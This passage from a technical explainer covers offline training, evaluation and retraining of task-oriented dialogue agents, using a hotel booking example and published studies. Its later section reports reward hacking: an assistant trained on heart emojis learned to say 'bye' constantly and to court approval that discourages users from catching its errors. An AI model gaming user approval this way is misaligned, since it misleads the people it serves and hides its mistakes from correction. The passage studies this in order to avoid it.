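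Suppose the developer accepts any correction rate from 0.3 to 0.95 as plausible. The worst case for GUESS is a rate of 0.3, which gives 0.605. Asking gives 0.8 at any rate, so the agent asks. It would do the same with any lower limit below the break-even rate of 0.857. The developer couldn't get such a range from the three fitted models, because even their lowest value for GUESS, 0.815, is higher than the value of asking. The range has to come from elsewhere, such as a small sample of guesses checked against guests' stays, or published figures like the 38 per cent for football viewers.

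Asking unnecessarily does the hotel little harm. If the true rate were 0.95, an agent that always asked would lose 0.0325 per request compared with guessing. If the rate were 0.3, an agent that guessed would lose 0.195 per request compared with asking. If those were the only two possibilities, asking would be better whenever the chance of the lower rate was above one in seven.

In other settings, caution can hurt performance more. Guo and colleagues object to both approaches above. A penalty on disagreement may apply even when the disagreement has no consequences. For example, one user model might predict that a guest will write "the 19th" and another "next Friday", although both replies lead to the same booking. The worst-case method uses a single pessimistic model, regardless of how likely that model is. It also fixes the set of models in advance, and a badly chosen set can make it more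 cautious than the developer intended.

Their alternative keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate model. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that guests correct 95 per cent of wrong dates, and a 5 per cent chance that they correct 30 per cent. Worst-case planning would always ask. The belief-based method draws N candidates and, in its most cautious form, uses the worst of them:

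| Candidates drawn | Chance of including the low rate | Value of GUESS | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.821 | Guess |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.810 | Guess |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.790 | Ask |

More candidates make the agent more cautious, and Guo and colleagues prove that the value never rises as N grows. In experiments on simulated robots, their method clearly beat the best earlier results on 9 of 18 combinations of task and dataset and was competitive on the others. But it has the same weakness as the disagreement penalty. If the belief covers only the rates 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, no number of candidates can bring GUESS below 0.815.

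### Optimism with a matching penalty

It may seem that an optimistic user model is always dangerous. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, show that it can be safe if the reward changes with it. They train the model of the environment and the policy together to maximise the same quantity. For a single decision, it rests on this inequality:

log( true average return ) ≥ average over the model's outcomes of [ log R + log( p / q ) ]

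R is the return, p is an outcome's true probability, and q is its probability in the model. The inequality holds for any model. If the model gives a good outcome too high a probability, p/q is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and acts as a penalty.

The model that maximises the right-hand side is optimistic, because its probabilities are proportional to p × R. For the hotel's GUESS, with the true correction rate of 0.3, it looks like this:

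| Outcome of GUESS | Return | True probability p | Model's probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 | 0.50 | 0.826 |
| Wrong date, guest corrects it | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.174 |
| Wrong date, nobody notices | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

In this model, guests correct every wrong date. With the ordinary returns, GUESS would seem to be worth 0.948 and the agent would guess. With the adjusted reward, the right date is worth log 1 + log(0.50/0.826) and the corrected one log 0.7 + log(0.15/0.174). Both come to −0.50, the logarithm of 0.605. Asking is worth log 0.8, or −0.22, so the agent asks. (The theorem requires positive rewards, but giving an unnoticed error a return just above 0 would barely change these figures.)

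Conditioning on success carries a similar penalty but still overrates GUESS, because it makes the probability of success grow exponentially with the return. Taking the logarithm of the return first makes that probability proportional to the return, which preserves the ordinary average.

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem in which one position offers a slightly higher reward, but wind blows the agent away from it half the time. Their method learned to avoid that position, while a similar earlier method without the logarithm chose it and earned less. In a grid world with random slips, the optimistic model made slips towards the goal more likely, and the agent learned faster than one trained with the true probabilities.

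This method would be harder to use for dialogue, because p is unknown. It estimates p/q with a classifier, a program that learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the guarantee holds only if the classifier is as accurate as possible. The real transitions can come only from the log when training is offline. A classifier trained on the hotel's filtered export would learn the behavior of the guests in the export as the real behavior. The adjusted value of GUESS would then be log 0.908, and the agent would guess.

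The guarantee didn't cover the team's larger experiments with simulated robots either. The adjusted reward discouraged exploration and hurt performance in those experiments, so the team kept the optimistic model but trained the policy on the original reward. Those agents could gather new experience from the real environment during training, which an offline dialogue agent cannot do.

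## Testing the policy and updating it with new conversations

After training an agent on a log or against a user model, a developer still has to find out how it behaves with new users. Tests with old transcripts and simulated users are easy to run and can expose a poor policy before it reaches anyone, but they can't measure how often real users correct the agent's errors. Measuring that requires a small trial with real users.

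### Scoring the policy on old transcripts

Researchers on task-oriented dialogue have usually relied on the corpus-based success rate. A program goes through recorded conversations, replaces the old agent's messages with the new policy's, and checks by rule whether the new messages contain what the user wanted. The user's messages are kept as recorded, so they still respond to the old agent, and the new policy's mistakes don't affect what the user says next.

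Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how misleading this can be. They scored four systems on MultiWoz, then collected 400 conversations between each system and paid workers, who reported whether they had achieved their goal:

| System | Corpus success | Learned critic | Success with a simulated user | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
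| AuGPT | 67.2% | 52.45 | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 51.76 | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| LAVA_kl | 94.8% | 48.95 | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 49.00 | 25.9% | 55.3% |

LAVA_kl was trained with corpus success as its reward, and on that measure it beat the human operators in the recordings, who scored 82.3 per cent. AuGPT had the lowest corpus success of the four systems but did best with people. Across the four, the correlation between corpus success and success with people was −0.46.

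The learned critic was the team's alternative. It is a Q-function that evaluates a fixed policy π instead of improving one, and it trains towards the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next recorded state and π(s′) is the message the policy would send there. The critic therefore always judges a new message at the end of a genuine conversation. Its scores had a correlation of 0.755 with success with people. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because four pairs of unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The critic also placed LAVA_kl just below HDSA, although people succeeded more often with LAVA_kl.

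A critic still uses only the user replies in the log. If the hotel trained one on its filtered export, the critic would assign GUESS a value of 0.908, and the policy that always guesses would pass.

### Why reweighting cannot repair the users' replies

Importance weighting estimates a new policy's return without any Q-function. It counts a recorded conversation more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. The probability of a conversation is a product of the agent's choices and the user's replies:

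P(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Dividing this by the same expression for the behaviour policy π_β gives the weight. The user dynamics T appear in both and cancel:

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_β(aₜ | sₜ)

The average of w times the return then estimates the new policy's expected return. The method's main advantage is that the developer needs no model of the user. But the cancellation assumes that future users will reply as the recorded ones did. In the hotel's export, guesses make up 40 per cent of the conversations, so for a policy that always guesses, each guess has a weight of 2.5 and each question a weight of 0, and the estimate is again 0.908.

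To repair it, the developer would also have to reweight the guests' replies. That requires knowing what the filter removed, which the developer can't learn from the agent's probabilities.

Even with a sound log, importance weighting needs a great deal of data. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes an unusually favourable case. The team's system, NJFun, told callers about things to do in New Jersey. In 42 kinds of situation it chose at random between two actions, so the team knew every probability exactly. They estimated a policy's return by averaging the returns of the recorded dialogues in which every random choice agreed with that policy. Out of 311 dialogues, between 5 and 15 matched each of the six policies they compared. Each further choice halves the expected number of matches, so if each dialogue contained 20 such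 choices, only about one in a million would match a given policy.

Twelve dialogues matched the policy that the team later adopted, and callers had completed the task in ten of them, or 83 per cent. A model of the callers fitted to all 311 dialogues predicted 77 per cent. When the system used the policy with new callers, they completed 64 per cent of their tasks. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the team had chosen the policy because it looked best in the same dialogues. Short dialogues also contain fewer random choices and so match a given policy more easily. The plain average doesn't correct for this, so it probably gave too much weight to calls that went smoothly.

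### Varying the correction rate

A stress test shows whether the choice of policy depends on the correction rate. The developer simulates a guest who objects with probability c whenever the agent books the wrong date. The developer then compares the trained policy with a version that always asks, using several values of c, and looks for the value at which their returns cross.

If each conversation contains at most one error, two settings are enough, because the return is a straight line in c:

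R(c) = (1 − c) × R(0) + c × R(1)

The line for GUESS crosses the value of asking at the break-even rate of 0.857. If a conversation can contain several errors, the line becomes a curve and the developer has to test intermediate values.

The crossing point depends on other estimates too. The table shows how it moves with the agent's chance of guessing the right date and with the value of asking:

| Chance that the guess is right | Asking is worth 0.75 | Asking is worth 0.80 | Asking is worth 0.85 |
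|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

In the bottom left cell, guessing would be better than asking even if guests corrected only 38 per cent of errors, as the football viewers did with planted ones, while in the top right cell it could never be better. Between these extremes, the right choice depends on how guests actually behave, which the developer has to measure. A test report should therefore give the crossing point and the loss on either side of it, because a success rate calculated at one assumed value of c would show neither.

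### Simulated users as a test

A language model can play guests with a fuller range of habits, and a developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people. GPT-4o was the customer-service agent throughout, handling retail tasks from τ-bench. Changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

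The team then selected 18 tasks of varying difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer, counted the successes, and took three tasks from each of the six possible levels, from none to five. More than 300 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in some of these tasks. The team summarised the mismatch as

gap = Σ wᵢ × | success with people at level i − success with simulated users at level i |

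where wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i. For participants in the United States, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. The overall averages concealed most of it, since the agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of tasks with people and, by construction, in 50 per cent with simulated customers. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On those that had succeeded in three runs out of five, it succeeded with 39.0 per cent.

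Having only five runs probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The small sample is a less convincing explanation for the gap on tasks of medium difficulty.

The mismatch was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

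Seshadri and colleagues did not measure correction rates, but some of their results are relevant. Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their turns, twice as often as people did, and a question such as "Is that for the 19th?" can expose an error. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the user alone in 62 per cent of the human conversations and 40 per cent of the simulated ones. A simulation may therefore miss many failures that begin with a misunderstanding or a forgotten detail, when the agent most needs to check what the user meant.

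Simulated users can still rank systems well when the systems differ greatly. In the study by Lubis and colleagues, systems' success rates with a rule-based simulated user had a correlation of 0.991 with their success rates with people, even though the simulator put HDSA's rate 29 points too low. The hotel's decision is harder for a simulator because the two policies differ only in whether they rely on guests to catch mistakes, and simulators may well be wrong about how often guests do that. Trying several simulators gives the developer a range of results, but if they are all more helpful than real guests, the range won't include the true result.

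### A small pilot with real users

The hotel can measure the correction rate by letting the agent guess for about 100 guests who write "for Friday". The agent should use the exact wording and channel planned for the final service, and a random draw should pick the guests. About 50 of the guesses will be wrong. Say that guests correct 15 of these. The estimated correction rate p̂ is 0.30, and the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, is

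( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95 per cent confidence interval for c is about 0.19 to 0.44. The value of GUESS is then between 0.57 and 0.65, so the agent should ask.

An even smaller pilot would have been enough here. If guests corrected 85.7 per cent of wrong dates, only about one in 10,000 pilots with ten errors would record three or fewer corrections. If the result were nearer the break-even rate, the hotel would need more conversations. With 38 corrections out of 50, for example, the interval would run from 0.63 to 0.86, and the hotel could not yet rule out GUESS.

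The pilot works only if the hotel finds the 35 wrong dates that nobody mentioned. It can do so in several ways, each with its own gaps:

- **Follow-up.** The hotel contacts every guest in the pilot a day later and asks which date they meant. This is the most direct method, and it also lets the hotel fix the booking before any harm results. Some guests won't answer.
- **Audits.** Staff compare a random sample of bookings with other evidence, such as a flight time or an earlier email. An audit doesn't depend on the guest's cooperation, but many bookings will have no such evidence.
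- **Later events.** The hotel links each conversation to any cancellation, change of date, complaint or failure to arrive. These records cost little, but they take weeks to accumulate, and guests also cancel for other reasons.

The hotel has to give the guest a fair chance to object before sending the follow-up. If that message prompts the correction, the guest has not caught the error unaided, and counting the correction would inflate c.

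The follow-up can still be useful if some guests don't reply. For example, 15 of the 100 guests might correct the date in the chat. The follow-up might then find 25 more wrong dates and 40 right ones, with no reply from the other 20 guests. The correction rate would be 15/40, or 0.375, if all 20 had the right date, and 15/60, or 0.25, if all 20 had the wrong one. Both figures are far below 0.857, so the hotel can act without knowing which is closer to the true rate.

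### Learning from deliberate variation

Once the agent is in service, its conversations become the next training set. They will contain evidence about an alternative action only if the agent sometimes tries it, so Singh and colleagues made NJFun vary its actions. After recognising a caller's request, the system chose at random whether to ask for confirmation ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or carry on. It also varied how open-ended its questions were.

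The callers were 54 AT&T employees with set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The team counted a dialogue as a success only if the system searched for exactly the activity, place and time in the task, so a dialogue with an error that the caller never corrected counted as a failure. From the 311 dialogues, the program estimated how callers responded to each action and calculated the best policy. This policy mostly asked for confirmation when the speech recogniser's confidence was low, but the confidence threshold depended on the detail being confirmed and on how the call had gone so far.

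With 21 new callers, the share of completed tasks rose from 52 to 64 per cent. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), though a measure that gave partial credit showed a significant gain. The benefit came on the callers' third to sixth tasks, where completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent. On their first two tasks it fell from 66 to 55 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The learned policy may have suited people who already knew the system, since most of the training calls came from such people.

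The improvement did not show up in callers' ratings. The average rating, on a scale from −1 for "bad" to 1 for "good", fell from 0.18 to 0.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the team had trained on those ratings, it might have missed the benefit of confirming.

Random variation remains useful after the hotel's agent has learned to ask. If the agent always asked, the hotel would get no evidence about guesses and would not find out whether a new button for changing the date made guests correct more errors. With 2,000 ambiguous requests a month, guessing in a random 5 per cent of them lowers the total return of 1,600 by about 19.5 units, or 1.2 per cent. It also produces about 50 wrong guesses, enough to repeat the pilot every month.

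### Retraining on the agent's own conversations

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for retraining an agent on its own conversations. The paper considers a model that learns to predict recorded agents and then acts by predicting what a successful agent would do. Such a model can treat its own guess as evidence of knowledge that only the recorded agents had, as in the self-delusion described earlier. It can also be too cautious, because it evaluates a plan by how well the recorded agents carried it out.

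They illustrate excessive caution with a card game. A player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and a heart on the first pick wins half the time whatever follows. Any other sequence loses. If the recorded players chose at random, those who began with a diamond won only a quarter of their games, because most of them spoiled the sequence later. Bayes' rule then gives

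P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. But after a diamond, it would always pick two more diamonds and win.

Retraining on the model's own winning games removes the mistake, because its diamonds now win every time while its hearts still win half the time. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from ⅓ to ½, ⅔, and 0.8, and approaches 1. The paper proves that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite task with a yes-or-no reward, provided the first policy gives every action some chance.

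In the hotel's case, this kind of caution could make the agent guess. If 40 per cent of the recorded operators who asked for the date then typed it wrongly and the error ruined the booking, asking would average 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, in the log, compared with 0.605 for guessing. An agent that copies the date reliably would needlessly avoid asking, and its own conversations would show that asking is worth 0.8.

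Retraining corrects self-delusion for a different reason. In its own conversations, the agent chooses actions without hidden knowledge, so the outcomes show what its guesses lead to. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Experts in the training data knew the whole code, but the last five digits changed from game to game, so the model could not learn them. After training on the experts' games, the model predicted that its own attempts would succeed. The team then had it play, marked its unsuccessful attempts as failures and trained it on the results. A measure of the delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

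A second experiment used noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. When the model went first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83. A measure related to excessive caution fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. In theory, this measure is guaranteed to decline only in the limit. Neither game involved conversation.

The padlock experiment also depended on a program that had the code and could mark the failures, and a hotel has no such program. If the hotel weights conversations by their true returns, as in the linear formula described earlier, five rounds of retraining reduce the share of guesses from 50 to 20 per cent. If it records unnoticed errors as perfect bookings, guessing appears to be worth 0.955, and the odds of guessing grow by a factor of 0.955/0.8 each round, so that after five rounds the agent guesses 71 per cent of the time.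 This retrains the agent on its own conversations as if its mistakes never harmed guests, so the hotel should wait for the results of follow-ups and cancellations before each round.

### Two methods for live services

Alibaba's pharmacy assistant shows how a log can lead to a deployed agent without a user simulator. Wei and colleagues call their method, published in October 2025, Learn-to-Ask. At each turn of a recorded consultation, a language model reads the rest of the transcript and lists the important facts that the patient went on to provide. If there are none left, the right decision is to stop. The new agent proposes a question and a decision to continue or stop, and earns

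R = R_s × ( 1 + β R_a )

plus an adjustment for format. R_s is 1 if the decision matches the pharmacist's and 0 otherwise. R_a is 1 for a question that targets one of the listed facts, 0.5 for a relevant but less precise question, and 0 for an irrelevant one. A good question at the wrong time earns nothing.

On recorded consultations, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of precisely targeted questions from 13 to 41 per cent. The model correctly stopped in 93 per cent of finished consultations, up from 16 per cent before training. Plain imitation instead lowered the share of precisely targeted questions to 8 per cent and raised the share of correct stops to 74 per cent.

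The reward depends on what the recorded patients disclosed. A patient's reply to the agent's own question doesn't affect it, so a helpful patient can't inflate it. But a sensible question that the recorded patients tended to dodge would earn little reward, and an agent can learn to stop as early as the pharmacists did. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their experts liked to finish within three to five turns, and suggest a penalty for leaving out a critical safety question, such as one about allergies.

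In a four-week randomised test with real users, the deployed model obtained complete information in 93 per cent of cases, and 88 per cent of its questions were good. The paper gives no corresponding figures for the earlier model in the control group. Its best-known result is that conversations led to purchases 1.87 times as often as in past data from a human service, so differences in customers or season could account for some of the increase. Purchases also don't show whether the agent understood the patient's problem. The company's update routine addresses this more directly. Staff review ambiguous and poor conversations from the live service, and the company uses their judgements to recalibrate the reward before the next round of training.

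Iterative Policy Optimization (Jiang et al.), which appeared in November 2025 as Iterative PPO, turns the batch-online pattern described earlier into an algorithm. After each deployment, it calculates the discounted return that followed each of the agent's messages and fits a Q-function to these returns by supervised learning. Before the next deployment, it trains the policy to write messages with high Q-values.

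The justification is the policy improvement theorem. If the new policy's messages have an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's in every state, then the new policy's expected return is also at least as high from every state. The theorem assumes exact Q-values, which the method can only approximate.

This procedure suits the hotel's problem for two reasons. First, the guests in each batch reply to the current agent, so their replies reflect its wording and mistakes. Second, fitting the Q-function to observed returns averages lucky and unlucky guesses together. In the negotiation games described earlier, with a language model as the other party, four rounds of 400 conversations raised the average return on unseen scenarios in every game, including from 0.52 to 0.70 in the game about dividing items. Performance sometimes levelled off or slipped in later rounds, so the team kept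 the best version of each policy.

The method would fail with an agent that always guesses, because its log would contain no questions from which to learn the value of asking. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data with a more varied policy. The Q-function then needs a correction, such as importance weights, for the difference between the two policies.

The discount factor also needs care. The team multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each additional turn to encourage quick agreements. The hotel's return of 0.8 for asking already accounts for the guest's time, so discounting it would count that time twice. Asking would then be worth 0.72 and a corrected guess 0.63, and the break-even correction rate would fall from 0.857 to about 0.70.

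### Learning from users' reactions

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so developers may prefer to learn from what users do in the chat. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on heart emojis, which users attached to about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages. The team trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

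Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average predicted score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real reaction rate. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

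Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as average to receive one. The farewell was a sign of a satisfied user, not the cause, but the training program could not distinguish the two. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

This is a bad combination for an agent that makes mistakes. "You're booked for Friday. Have a wonderful stay, bye!" may well earn a heart from a guest who hasn't noticed that the date is wrong, and it discourages the guest from checking. The agent would get more approval and be corrected less often. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Reducing the weight on hearts to a third limited the damage. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent, helpfulness fell by 4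 per cent and "bye" appeared in 2 per cent of messages.

A user's next message contains more information than an emoji. In March 2026, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, described a way to learn from it without a separate reward. After the user has replied, the program shows the reply to the same language model and asks how likely each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known what the user would write. Each token yᵢ receives the score

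Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

where x is the conversation and o is the user's next message. If a user asked for yes or no, got a full sentence and complained, the superfluous words have negative scores and become less likely. Training on 14,000 conversations from WildChat raised Qwen3-8B's score on a test of instruction-following from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent, and its win rate on a broader test from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. Those conversations came from a collection that favours informative feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and a test of mathematics and coding showed a slight decline.

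The method can use an objection only if the user makes one. The team had to discard about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the original collection because the user wrote nothing after the first answer. A change of subject also gives little information. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated messages produced scores close to zero, and sometimes slightly positive. So if a guest overlooks the wrong date and asks about breakfast, training would not penalize the guess and might even reinforce it slightly.

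A correction might not teach the agent to ask, either. After the correction "I meant the 19th", the best answer in hindsight is to book the 19th, because nothing is left to clarify. Another guest's correction to the same request would favour the 12th. The agent could learn from both and keep guessing. The team did not test ambiguous requests like this, but a hotel could guard against the problem by comparing the average outcomes of asking and guessing.

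The researchers also warn that people could use their replies to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since the method can't distinguish sincere feedback from manipulation. To account for the silent failures, the hotel could add the guest's answer to the follow-up call to the transcript as the missing next message, so that a wrong date counts against the agent even when the guest said nothing in the chat.
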